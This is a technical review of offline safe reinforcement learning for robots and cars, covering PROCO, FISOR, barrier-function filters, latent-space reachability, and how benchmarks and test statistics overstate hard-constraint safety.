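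4. **Value learning.** The safety networks train on both the relabeled log and the simulated violations. The reward networks and the policy train only on the original log, so the model's errors can't distort them directly.

For simulated data, PROCO uses the most dangerous of the five predictions:

$$Q_h(s,a) = (1-\gamma)h(s) + \gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{i}\, V_h(s'_i)\Big\},$$

where $s'_i$ is the next state according to network $i$.

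PROCO checks the cost function before using it. The function must flag all 100 unsafe transitions and between 10% and 30% of the safe log. If it fails, the language model gets the percentages and tries again, up to ten times. In one task, a robot pushes a box and must keep at least 0.3 m from hazards. The first version of the function used that distance and flagged 2% of the log. The second used 0.6 m and flagged 40%, so the third used 0.45 m. In a walking task with a speed limit of 2.34, the function needed a lower threshold of 1.99, because the sensors report the speed at the end of a step and the robot may have moved faster during it.

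The quota is a weak point because it depends on where the logged states are, which has little to do with the hazard. If careful drivers rarely go near the wall, the program has to extend the forbidden zone far from the wall to flag 10% of their log. A log from careful drivers then produces a more restrictive policy than a log from reckless drivers, even though the wall and brakes are the same.

The programs are also simple. The one for the box task compares two groups of distance readings with two thresholds. Xue and colleagues say a human expert could write the function instead, and an engineer who knows the system probably should.

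### What PROCO's theorems cover

The first guarantee assumes that every infeasible state leads to a violation within $H$ steps under any policy, and that at least one of the networks predicts the true next state for every state and action. Every infeasible state then has a positive exact value if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. With labels of −1 and 25, this requires $26\gamma^H > 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that limits $H$ to about 325 steps, the same limit that discounting imposes on FISOR.

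The brakes example shows why the second assumption is hard to satisfy. Five networks trained on braking of up to 2 m/s² may all predict that a command of 5 m/s² slows the car at 5 m/s². If the real brakes can't exceed 3 m/s², all five predictions are wrong, and choosing the most dangerous one gives no protection. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that such errors can make a safety value overconfident in unsafe regions. Its method estimates the model's error from live observations while the system runs, which a purely offline method can't do.

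A further theorem allows for model error. Suppose a violation is certain after $t$ steps, and let $\delta$ bound the model's error per step, measured as total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that the model and the real system give to any event). With FISOR's labels, the bound becomes

$$Q_h \ \ge\ 26\,\gamma^t(1 - t\delta) - 1.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right side is about 23.5 at one step and 10.8 at ten. At 20 steps it is −1, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. With steps of 0.1 s, 20 steps corresponds to the car at 30 m. The cautious cost function helps because it brings the labeled violation closer, so the model has to be accurate for fewer steps. The published theorem measures $\delta$ as a KL divergence, but the bound is wrong for KL divergence, which can be smaller than the total variation distance. For example, two coins that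 land heads with probability 0.5 and 0.6 have a KL divergence of 0.02 but a total variation distance of 0.1.

The last theorem, the strongest, is that adding PROCO never lowers a logged state's safety value, however bad the model is, unless the new value is still positive. This is trivially true for a log without violations, where every value starts at −1, the minimum. For a log with violations, the proof has a gap because it treats the expectile as a quantile, so an engineer can't assume that a poor model is harmless. For example, a state with two logged actions valued at −1 and 20 has a positive expectile at $\tau = 0.9$. If simulated data lower the 20 to 8, the expectile becomes negative and the state counts as feasible, whereas a quantile would have kept its sign.

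### Results on 17 tasks without violations

Xue and colleagues took logs for 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, 12 in navigation and five with speed limits, and removed the unsafe data. States on the way to a violation stayed in. They set aside 100 unsafe transitions per task for checking the cost function, and normalized costs by a limit of 10 per episode. The table gives averages over all the tasks:

| Method | Return | Normalized cost | Tasks within the limit |
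|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

FISOR's cost of 107 per episode is more than twice that of plain imitation. This fits the argument about the constant value function, because without a working constraint FISOR just optimizes reward more effectively than imitation does.

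Adding PROCO to FISOR cuts its cost by 94% and lowers its return from 0.50 to 0.14. The drop in return overstates the loss, because FISOR alone reached 0.50 by violating the constraint. A fairer comparison is with FISOR trained on a log that includes violations, which Zheng and colleagues tested on nine of the same tasks with the same limit. Their FISOR averaged a return of 0.30 and a normalized cost of 0.35 on those nine tasks, while FISOR with PROCO averaged 0.15 and 0.36 in the later tests. The two papers' training settings differ somewhat, but PROCO seems to recover the safety of training on the full log, with about half the return.

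Some of the remaining returns are so low that the robot hardly does its task, such as the return of 0.03 on CarGoal2. PROCO kept a return of about 0.5 with zero cost on AntVelocity and HalfCheetahVelocity, the two speed-limited tasks with the best results. The two tasks over the cost limit both require a simple robot to press the right buttons, and the worse one had a normalized cost of 2.76.

A value of 0.60 still means six units of cost per episode, which violates a hard constraint. PROCO makes a log without violations about as useful as one with them, but it doesn't reduce the policy's violations to zero.

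### Which parts of PROCO matter

The ablations remove one part at a time:

| Version | Return | Normalized cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| No noise in the simulated steps | 0.14 | 0.86 | 10 |
| Simulated violations, log not relabeled | 0.17 | 1.01 | 9 |
| Log relabeled, no dynamics model | 0.19 | 1.27 | 7 |
| Cost function not checked | 0.15 | 1.45 | 8 |
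| Cost function not cautious | 0.17 | 1.51 | 10 |
| Simulated data also train reward and policy | 0.05 | 0.58 | 13 |

Relabeling the log without a dynamics model lowers FISOR's cost from 10.70 to 1.27, which is 93% of the total improvement. An engineer could do this in an afternoon with a handwritten function, so it is the sensible first step. Adding the model then raises the number of tasks within the limit from seven to 15.

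The simulated trajectories are only one step long. With two steps, the average cost rose to 0.87, and with five to 4.41. Almost all of the increase came from the navigation tasks, where the networks predict poorly. In the speed-limited tasks, even five steps did little harm. Because the trajectories are so short, PROCO can only find violations right next to the logged states. If the drivers never came within 5 m of the wall and the car covers at most 2 m per step, no simulated step reaches the wall. The cautious cost function therefore has to extend the forbidden zone to the logged states or close to them.

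Cost varied somewhat with the choice of language model. It was 0.60 with o4-mini, 0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.97 with DeepSeek R1.

PROCO's main results come from logs without violations, but the check on the cost function uses 100 unsafe samples per task. The average cost was 1.45 without any checking, 1.35 with one round of corrections allowed, 0.90 with five and 0.60 with ten. A team that has never recorded a violation can still apply the 10–30% quota, which needs only safe data, so its average cost would probably be between 0.60 and 1.45. Xue and colleagues don't report that case.

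When 10%, 20%, 50% and then all of the unsafe data were added back to the logs, PROCO's return hardly changed and its cost rose moderately, probably because the policy also imitated some of the unsafe actions. Across three random samples of 10%, PROCO's average cost was between 0.73 and 0.76, and FISOR's was between 6.75 and 7.05. A few violations are therefore not enough for FISOR. This is consistent with the expectile's bias toward the safer logged actions. The choice became a trade-off only with all the unsafe data, when PROCO was safer and FISOR alone had a higher return.

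PROCO also has limits that more data wouldn't remove. Its cost function can only use logged sensor readings, so it can't express a constraint on pressure if the log doesn't include pressure. PROCO also works on lists of numbers, not camera images.

### Warning signs before training

An engineer can find most of these problems by inspecting the log before training anything:

- Few separate trajectories contain a violation. A thousand violating steps from one crash describe a single place.
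- The largest graded $h$ in the log is well below zero, so nothing came near the boundary.
- The strongest logged actions are far weaker than the equipment allows. Braking of 2 m/s² from a car rated at 5 m/s² is an example. The comparison should cover the states close to hazards separately, since hard braking on an open road doesn't show that anyone braked hard near the wall.
- Many episodes end while the system is still moving toward a hazard.
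- The log doesn't record who ended an episode or whose action the system carried out.
- A known formula finds no infeasible state in the log. For the car, this means that no logged state has $v^2 > 10d$.

After fitting the safety value and before training the policy, the engineer can check the average $V_h$, which Zheng and colleagues monitor to choose $M$. In a log without violations, this average stays near −1 whatever $M$ is, so an average that doesn't change with $M$ is a clear sign of the constant solution. The engineer should also evaluate $V_h$ at a few states that are certainly infeasible, such as 30 m at 20 m/s. If $V_h$ is negative there, the learned region is useless near the boundary, however low the training loss is.

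### Collecting boundary data deliberately

If the log fails these checks, the most reliable remedy is to deliberately collect the missing data, much of which can be gathered in safe conditions. For example, one full stop from 20 m/s on an empty road can distinguish two cars that a billion ordinary transitions could not tell apart. The car whose brakes reach 5 m/s² stops in 40 m, while the one whose brakes reach only 3 m/s² takes 67 m.

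A dynamics model can use that test directly, because braking works the same way near a wall as far from one. FISOR can't, because it only compares actions logged in similar states, and nobody braked hard close to the wall. The engineer can instead place an imaginary wall on the empty road and compute $d$ and $h$ from its position. A driver who brakes too late then drives through the imaginary wall, which adds a real trajectory labeled as a violation to the log without any damage. This method works wherever the hazard doesn't affect the motion until contact, so it wouldn't work for pedestrians, who react to the car.

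For traffic, simulation is the usual choice. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stages failures because logs of competent driving rarely contain any. Partly trained drivers make systematic mistakes such as braking late and running red lights. Random noise on the controls causes other mistakes, and scripted events make a good driver brake for no reason or keep accelerating toward a hazard. Episodes don't reset after a mistake, so the log includes the consequences. At every step, an expert program also records what it would have done.

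The scripted events withhold braking only while the expert could still stop, so each event starts in a recoverable situation. They are therefore also suitable for real vehicles, and Qu and colleagues suggest using a proving ground with a safety driver. For the braking car, a run that coasts to 45 m and then stops proves that 45 m is feasible. A series of such runs can move the supported boundary from 100 m almost to 40 m without a crash. These runs can't show that 35 m is infeasible, which takes a real or simulated violation, a formula, or a rule that excludes unfamiliar states.

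How much of each episode to keep depends on how early a violation becomes unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) built a log of two million transitions, half from a learning agent and half from random actions, which made the failures more varied. It kept only the 100 transitions before each violation. That is enough for a car that can stop in four seconds, but with a slower hazard the same filter would delete the moment when the violation became unavoidable. The log also needs many safe runs through the same states, or the algorithm can't learn which action would have avoided the violation.

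The training data may need extra copies of rare emergency maneuvers. If at 45 m a log has 1,000 ordinary approaches that hit the wall and only five full stops, about 0.5% of the actions in that state are safe. MoViL, with its usual cutoff of 10%, would drop the state, and FISOR would also mark it infeasible. Repeating the five stops until they make up a large enough share of the data corrects this, and is legitimate in a nearly deterministic system.

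Failures should train the safety values without becoming examples to imitate. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, tested this with 200,000 samples of indoor navigation, a tenth of them from runs that ended in a collision. They used implicit Q-learning with a collision penalty in the reward:

| Use of the collision data | Test runs ending in collision |
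|---|---|
| Critics only | 10.9% |
| None | 12.3% |
| Critics and policy | 14.8% |

Training only the critics on the collision data gave a collision rate 3.9 percentage points lower than training both the critics and the policy on it. That difference exceeds the spread of 1.6 to 3 points between repeated trials. The improvement over leaving the collision data out was 1.4 points, which is within that spread. FISOR already gives violating actions zero weight in the states it classifies as feasible, so its policy doesn't learn those actions there as long as its safety values are right. Plain imitation lacks this protection, as do methods that clone the whole log before adding a filter. For those methods, the engineer should keep the staged failures in a separate file and train the policy without them.

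## Treating states outside the logs as unsafe

A log without violations shows where people have operated the system without trouble, but not where danger begins. An engineer can treat the edge of the logged area as the edge of safety and train the controller to stay inside it, without simulating crashes or writing constraints.

The braking car shows why this can work. Suppose every logged drive ends with the car at rest in front of the wall, and no driver brakes harder than 2 m/s². Every logged state satisfies $v^2 \le 4d$, because a car outside that region couldn't have stopped in time. From each logged state, the driver's next action leads to another logged state, so the logged states form a control-invariant set. A controller can stay in that set using only braking the drivers demonstrated.

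FISOR in its current form can't learn to treat states outside the logs as unsafe, because it trains only on logged transitions, all of which end in logged states. The network needs examples from just outside the data, which usually have to come from a learned dynamics model or a generative model.

### In-distribution barrier functions

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, produce the missing examples in three steps:

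1. Train a network to imitate the log. For each state, it outputs a probability density over actions.
2. At each logged state, draw random actions and keep those whose density is below a threshold.
3. Predict where each of these unlikely actions leads one step later, and label that state unsafe.

They then train a barrier function much as Robey and colleagues do, but use these states instead of samples from a layer around the data. Sampling actions is easier than sampling such a layer, because an action may have only two or three numbers even when the state comes from a camera. An autoencoder first compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the dynamics model works on those.

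They tested the filter on a robot crossing a room with an obstacle in the middle and on a car in a corridor with right-angle turns. The unfiltered controllers head straight for the goal and straight down the corridor. Intervention is the total squared change that the filter makes to the actions:

| Filter | Room: time in violation | Room: intervention | Corridor: time in collision | Corridor: intervention |
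|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Imitation density, strictest threshold | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Disagreement between dynamics models, best threshold | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The density filter rejects unlikely actions one at a time, while the barrier limits how fast the system approaches the edge of the data. That is probably why the barrier did better while interfering less. The comparison is a little unfair, because the two simpler filters let the original action through when none of 200 sampled alternatives passes. Castañeda and colleagues note that their training enforces the barrier conditions only at sampled points, so nothing guarantees that the system stays near the data.

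An unlikely action can be safe. If drivers never exceed 2 m/s², full braking at 110 m and 20 m/s looks very unlikely. After 0.1 s of it, the car would be at 108 m and 19.5 m/s, which is safer than anything the drivers did, but the method labels this state unsafe. If another driver passed through the same state, the training data contain both safe and unsafe labels for it.

### Conservative control barrier functions

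Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, lower the barrier at unfamiliar states without labeling them. They start from a log that contains both safe and unsafe states and borrow a term from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that reduces the estimated value of unlogged actions. At each safe state, they sample actions $a_i$ uniformly, predict the next states $s'_i$, and add to the loss

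$$w\,T \ln \sum_i \exp\!\big(B(s'_i)/T\big).$$

This is a smooth version of the maximum, so it mostly pushes down the successors that look safest. With $T = 0.7$, three successors valued at 0.5, 0 and −0.5 receive 58%, 28% and 14% of the push. At a logged safe state, another loss term pushes $B$ back up. At other states, only the network's smoothness does, so $B$ ends up lower there.

Conservative Q-learning also raises the value of the logged successor. Tabbara and Sibai omit this term so that the ordinary barrier terms set the values of logged states. Restoring it raised the average collision rate from 1.3% to 46.7% in a navigation task with camera images.

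Training starts with the autoencoder, if there are images, and a control-affine dynamics model. The barrier comes next, and at run time it filters a controller trained separately. In the camera task, these percentages of runs had a collision:

| Controller | No filter | Barrier without the new term | Conservative barrier | In-distribution barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the whole log | 36% | 6% | 0% | 14% |
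| Imitation of safe trajectories | 22% | 16% | 0% | 10% |
| Hand-written goal seeker | not reported | 20% | 4% | 80% |

The conservative barrier reduced the first controller's success rate from 98% to 86%, and the goal-seeking controller reached its goal in only 58% of its runs. When the controllers received exact positions instead of images, the barrier prevented every collision even without the new term.

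Tabbara and Sibai averaged the normalized cost over five controllers on two speed-limited robots, with a limit of 20. The conservative barrier lowered the average from 1.49 to 0.59 on Swimmer and from 0.74 to 0.31 on Hopper. The in-distribution barrier raised it to 5.1 on Swimmer and 2.23 on Hopper. However, they chose the best settings and checkpoints separately for each trained barrier. If they used test runs to make those choices, an engineer with only a log couldn't do the same.

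Tabbara and Sibai applied this remedy literally by labeling every state reached by a random action as unsafe. Average cost rose from 1.49 without a filter to 6.92 with the resulting filter on Swimmer, and from 0.74 to 1.02 on Hopper. A larger network didn't fix this. Many random actions lead to states almost identical to logged ones, so the network receives opposite labels for neighboring states. A filter that depends on the slope of $B$ can then push the system the wrong way.

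### FASP

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds the pessimism into the critics. Its method, FASP, scores each logged state and action by the worst discounted cost over the next several steps of its trajectory. With a cost of 1 and a discount of 0.95, a violation $k$ steps ahead gives a score of $0.95^k$. Scores above 0.5 count as unsafe, so the unsafe label covers the 13 steps before each logged violation. Because the score depends on what the behavior policy did, FASP also labels states unsafe when a better policy would have recovered from them.

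A conditional autoencoder then learns to generate states and actions for a given score and remaining cost, and a classifier picks out the unsafe ones. To get unfamiliar examples, Tao and colleagues feed the autoencoder scores and costs slightly outside the logged range and keep the outputs that it reconstructs badly. Training raises the cost critic's estimates and lowers the reward critic's estimates for both the unsafe and the unfamiliar examples.

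They also derive how low the reward threshold $\epsilon_r$ must be for every safe action to outrank every unsafe one:

$$\epsilon_r < r_{\max} - \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}},$$

where $H$ is the most steps that can pass before the violation. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about −0.15 for 14 steps and −1.7 for 100. The derivation treats $\epsilon_r$ as a reward repeated at every later step, but training applies it to the whole discounted sum. If rewards can be negative, the threshold should therefore be divided by $1-\gamma$.

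On nine DSRL tasks, FASP averaged a return of 0.72 and a normalized cost of 0.08, against 0.48 and 0.25 for FISOR. Almost all of FISOR's cost came from AntRun, where its cost was 2.31 in these runs but 0.03 in its own paper. On the other eight tasks, FISOR had a nonzero cost on one (0.06) and FASP on four. FASP had a higher return on every task, but FISOR's record is arguably better for a hard constraint. FASP also trains its policy with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit, so its constraint is soft.

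No reported experiment removes the unfamiliar examples, so their contribution is unknown. On AntVelocity, extending the lookahead from 1 step to 14 cut the cost from 2.66 to 0.07 but also lowered the return from 1.21 to 0.83. At 24 steps, the cost was zero and the return fell to 0.41.

### Reachability inside a world model

Some failures, such as a toppling stack of blocks, are hard to express as a distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) handles them with a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a latent state and predicts how actions change it. A classifier detects failures in the latent state, and the safety value is learned from transitions that the world model predicts.

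A learned model's predictions go wrong where it has no data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which an imagined car drives into a forbidden area missing from the training data. In the next predicted image, the car has jumped to a safe place. Training on such transitions produces a safety value function that rates entering the area as harmless.

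Their method, UNISafe, trains five or ten extra networks to predict the next latent state, each with an average and a spread. Its uncertainty $u$ is the entropy of the pooled prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, the outcome is noisy but understood, and $u$ is zero. If each confidently predicts something different, $u$ is large. In the sign convention used here, UNISafe replaces $h$ with

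$$\tilde h = \max\{h,\ \eta\,(u - \epsilon)\},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive scale and $\epsilon$ the threshold, and applies the usual discounted recursion. The value therefore also marks familiar states from which the system can't avoid entering unfamiliar ones. A novelty alarm alone would go off too late.

In one test, a value learned from 1,000 safe trajectories of a simulated car, which never entered the forbidden area, correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. A version that checked only whether the predicted latent state was familiar identified 56% of the unsafe states, because the world model tends to predict familiar-looking states even in unfamiliar situations.

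A harder test had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one:

| What the filter counts as failure | Failed | Succeeded | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Known failures | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar states, trained on successes only | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar states (UNISafe) | 20% | 72% | 8% |
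| The same, with noise also counted as uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% |

Training only on successes, as an engineer with no logged violations would have to, helped about as much as knowing the failures. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but one attempt in five still failed.

A later paper, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), refines the filter by using the latent safety value as a barrier in an optimization instead of switching abruptly to a backup policy. *When World Models Lie* shows that the filter can fail when the networks all make similar wrong predictions. In its simulation, a car drives onto a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement stays low across the whole area, and the car collides under UNISafe. The paper proposes a filter that compares each prediction with the next image and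 judges safety by the worst latent state within the recent error, so it can respond only after a prediction has failed.

A latent state can also omit information needed to tell safe states from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe and an unsafe state share one latent state, the filter must treat them alike. For example, a single photograph of the braking car at 30 m doesn't show whether it is moving at 10 m/s, which is feasible, or at 20 m/s, which isn't. A filter given only that photograph has to stop the car at both speeds or at neither.

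### Safe states that nobody logged

In the cautious drivers' log, a car travelling at 20 m/s is always at least 100 m from the wall. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs only 40 m to stop, so treating states outside the log as unsafe rules out 60 m of road it could safely use.

Tayal and colleagues make this complaint about both barrier methods, which they say underestimate the true safe set. In their test with a steering vehicle, they report safe-set volumes of 83.3% for the in-distribution barrier, 90.9% for the conservative one and 92.6% for V-OCBF. These figures support the complaint only weakly. The volumes come from running the controllers, and plain imitation, which has no barrier, gets 42.5%, so a low figure can mean that the controller crashed from a state rather than that a barrier wrongly excluded it. The log also came from random steering that started all over the arena, so there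 were few unfamiliar states for a barrier to exclude.

The complaint is still right in principle, as the braking example shows. A better test would leave a safe part of the arena out of the log and measure how much of that part each filter forbids.

### Doomed states inside the log

The opposite error, accepting an infeasible state because it is common in the logs, is more serious. If a supervisor often stops the recording at 30 m and 20 m/s, as in the earlier example, the logs contain many approaches to that infeasible state. An imitation network then assigns the approach a high density, the world-model networks make similar predictions about it, and barrier training pushes $B$ above zero there. All of these filters let the car reach a state from which it must crash.

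Castañeda and colleagues explicitly require that the log contain no state from which failure is already certain. For their corridor test, they drove the car by hand to make sure the log contained none. Most existing logs have not been checked for such states.

Logged crashes don't solve the problem for every method. Tabbara and Sibai label each state by whether it is safe at that moment, so the car at 30 m gets a safe label even if the log contains the crash two seconds later. FASP would miss it too, because it only catches crashes within 13 steps, and at ten steps per second this one comes after 20. UNISafe uses a recursion, so it can trace a known failure back further. If the recording stopped before the crash, though, UNISafe has no failure to trace unless its world model predicts the crash correctly. The engineer should therefore correct such endings first, as described for interrupted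 episodes.

### Setting the threshold

Seo and colleagues set UNISafe's threshold using trajectories held out from training. For each trajectory, they find the level that only a small share of its steps, say 5%, exceeds. They then sort these levels from smallest to largest and take the one at position $\lceil 0.95(N+1) \rceil$, where $N$ is the number of trajectories. For 99 trajectories, that is the 95th. With fewer than 19, no finite threshold gives 95% confidence.

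This conformal calibration limits false alarms on trajectories like the logged ones, but it doesn't limit missed dangers. Even the allowed false alarms can do harm. A 5% false alarm rate means 50 false alarms in a 1,000-step trajectory, and the recursion treats each one as a failure and also marks as unsafe any state that can't avoid it.

When in doubt, it is better to set the threshold too low than too high. In the simulated car test, raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognized from 95% to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states recognized from 93% to 85%.

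A density threshold for the in-distribution barrier is harder to choose, because density depends on the number of action variables. If each action variable runs from −1 to 1, a driver who acts uniformly at random has a density of 0.125 with three variables and 0.0625 with four. A threshold of 0.1 would flag none of this driver's actions with three variables and all of them with four. Setting the threshold at a low percentile of the densities of held-out logged actions avoids this problem. But this may not be enough. Tabbara and Sibai tried three thresholds on Swimmer and Hopper with two network sizes, and none gave a lower average cost than using no filter.

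To estimate how often the filter misses dangers, the engineer can withhold one distinctive maneuver or area from training and count how often the filter flags it, since calibration on familiar trajectories can't measure those misses.

### Starting outside the data

In theory, a barrier should bring the system back to the safe region. With $B = 4d - v^2$, which is zero at the edge of the cautious drivers' log, a car that starts at $d = 50$ m and $v = 20$ m/s has $B = -200$. The rate condition with $\kappa = 0.5$ then requires braking at 4.5 m/s², which the car can do and which stops it in time. A trained network is unlikely to be this accurate, because its unsafe training examples were only one step outside the log and the dynamics model's training data included no braking above 2 m/s². The in-distribution method may even have labeled the results of hard braking as unsafe.

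Seo and colleagues assume that the system starts in a familiar, safe state. Outside the data, $\tilde h$ is already positive. As with the states described earlier that already violate the constraint, an action that returns to the data immediately can have the same value as one that stays outside, so the filter has little basis for choosing a way back.

The controller should therefore take over only if the current state resembles those in the logs. If the system later moves outside the logged states, it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the learned networks, such as a tested emergency stop or a human operator. Passing the original action through unchanged, as the simpler filters in Castañeda and colleagues' comparison do, removes the protection when it matters most.

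### When to prefer this to simulated violations

PROCO can simulate violations only if someone can describe the constraint in terms of the logged sensor readings. Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe requires no such description, so it suits camera images and hazards that nobody can list in advance, such as the many ways a Jenga tower can fall. It also suits tasks that the log covers well, because the controller has little reason to leave the data and loses little reward by staying within it.

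If the constraint is known, simulating violations is usually better than treating states outside the logs as unsafe, especially when the new policy has to go beyond what the operators did. The boundary between safe and unsafe states then depends on the hazard rather than on the operators' habits.

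## Testing whether the policy keeps the constraint

Most published evidence for hard-constraint methods comes from DSRL, a benchmark that tests a soft constraint. It limits only the average cost, so FISOR passes on CarGoal1 despite a cost of 8.3 per episode. In the original FISOR results, Zheng and colleagues report a cost of 0.00 on only 7 of 26 tasks.

The later methods have the same problem. FOCAL has a cost of 0.00 on 10 of its 26 tasks, and MoViL on 5 of 17. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their results show safety under the benchmark's average-cost rule, not at every state. Wang and Zhang define their goal as a total cost of exactly zero but count anything up to 10 per episode as safe. *FAWAC* (2024) aims for "persistent safety" but uses cost limits of 10, 20 and 40.

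### What the averages hide

Even a score of 0.00 may not mean zero violations. With a limit of 10, any average cost below 0.05 per episode rounds to 0.00. If each violating step has a cost of 1, a policy could have two violating steps in 60 test episodes and still score 0.00.

Averaging over DSRL's three standard cost limits can also hide a failure. Under the Safety-Gymnasium limits of 20, 40 and 80, a policy that ignores the limit and incurs a cost of 34 per episode has normalized costs of 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43. Their average is 0.99, just below the threshold of 1, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 70%.

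The scores also average over three training runs, but an engineer deploys only one policy. Keswani and colleagues give FOCAL's cost on CarGoal2 as 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so one run must have scored about 1.9, nearly twice the permitted cost, while the other two were close to zero. Their table lists FISOR on CarGoal1 as 0.83 ± 0.57, so at least one of its three policies scored 1.16 or more.

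The benchmark's formula allows a stricter test. Liu and colleagues add a small positive number to both the policy's cost and the limit, so the limit can be zero. With a limit of zero, the score is at most 1 only if the policy had no cost in any test episode. The FISOR, FOCAL and MoViL papers don't report this test.

### Comparing FISOR, FOCAL and MoViL

The published averages use different limits, so the last column converts them back to cost per episode:

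| Suite | Method | Limit | Return | Normalized cost | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | FISOR | 10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| | FOCAL | 10 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | FISOR | 5 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| | FOCAL | 5 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| | MoViL | 10 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| | FISOR, in Wang and Zhang's paper | 10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| MetaDrive | FISOR | 5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
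| | FOCAL | 5 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| | MoViL | 10 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| | FISOR, in Wang and Zhang's paper | 10 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 3.8 |

MoViL has the lowest cost and the highest return on both suites where Wang and Zhang tested it. Its advantage on MetaDrive is large, but on Bullet-Safety-Gym its cost is only slightly below FISOR's original figure. There are no MoViL results for Safety-Gymnasium, which includes the navigation tasks with scattered hazards, so the table can't show that MoViL is the best method overall.

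The two Safety-Gymnasium rows cover different tasks because Keswani and colleagues replaced two box-pushing tasks with the Hopper and Walker2d speed-limit tasks. On their set, FISOR and FOCAL both average a cost of 0.39, but this tie depends on the choice of tasks. On the seven tasks that both papers include, FOCAL's average cost is 0.44 and FISOR's is 0.29, although FOCAL also has a higher return (0.39 compared with 0.33).

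FISOR's results look less certain in Wang and Zhang's later comparison. FISOR doesn't use the cost limit, so doubling the limit from 5 to 10 should halve its normalized cost, to about 0.05 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.12 on MetaDrive. Their reported costs are about three times as high. On the MetaDrive task with easy roads and dense traffic, FISOR exceeds the limit with a normalized cost of 1.26, or 12.6 units per episode, which is ten times the 1.25 in the original paper. FISOR would also exceed the original limit of 5 on three more tasks.

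Wang and Zhang don't say whether they retrained FISOR or took the figures from elsewhere, so the cause is unclear. Keswani and colleagues' FISOR averages match the 2024 figures to two decimals on all 24 shared tasks. Three new training runs per task are unlikely to match so exactly, so their paper probably reuses the 2024 figures and doesn't help identify the cause.

All three main comparisons also omit a simple baseline, a policy trained to imitate only the trajectories that met the cost limit. Liu and colleagues trained such a policy, and it stayed within the looser limits on 19 of the 23 tasks in their main table. Zheng and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues compare their methods with a policy that imitates the whole log and fails on every task. A new method should beat the policy that imitates only safe trajectories, since an engineer can build that policy in an afternoon.

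### How many clean episodes are enough?

Zheng and colleagues test each task with 20 episodes for each of three training runs, or 60 in total. Suppose all 60 are free of violations. If the true probability of a violation in an episode is $p$, a clean result in $n$ independent episodes has probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that the test can't reject at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

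For $n = 60$, this gives 4.9%, so a policy that crashes in one episode out of 21 could still pass. A policy with a true crash rate of 1% would pass more than half the time.

The 4.9% figure treats the three trained policies as one. Each policy ran for only 20 episodes, and 20 clean episodes leave a rate of up to 13.9% for that policy. Stricter requirements need many more tests:

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean episodes needed |
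|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Long episodes don't reduce these numbers, because the steps within an episode aren't independent tests. A car that starts in an easy position may stay out of danger for all 1,000 steps of an episode.

The calculation also assumes that the engineer chose the policy before the test. If an engineer tests 20 versions for 60 episodes each, and every version has a true violation rate of 5%, the chance that at least one passes without a violation is about 61%. An engineer who deploys a version because it passed therefore needs to test it again on new episodes. One violation in 60 episodes raises the upper limit to 7.7%, and leaving that episode out because the failure looked unusual would invalidate the result.

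Tests can show that violations are rare, but a claim that they never happen requires a proof, because the upper confidence limit on the violation rate stays above zero however many episodes run without a violation.

### Measures that suit a hard constraint

The most useful single figure is the share of episodes with any violation, reported with its upper confidence limit. Average cost can be the same whether a policy violates the constraint for a few steps in every episode or for many steps in one episode, but the share is higher in the first case.

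Binary costs don't reflect severity, so a test should also record the largest graded $h$ in each episode, or the impact speed where $h$ is only a distance. In episodes without a violation, the largest $h$ shows how close the policy came to one. If the braking car always stops with 10 cm to spare, a slightly wet road could cause a crash.

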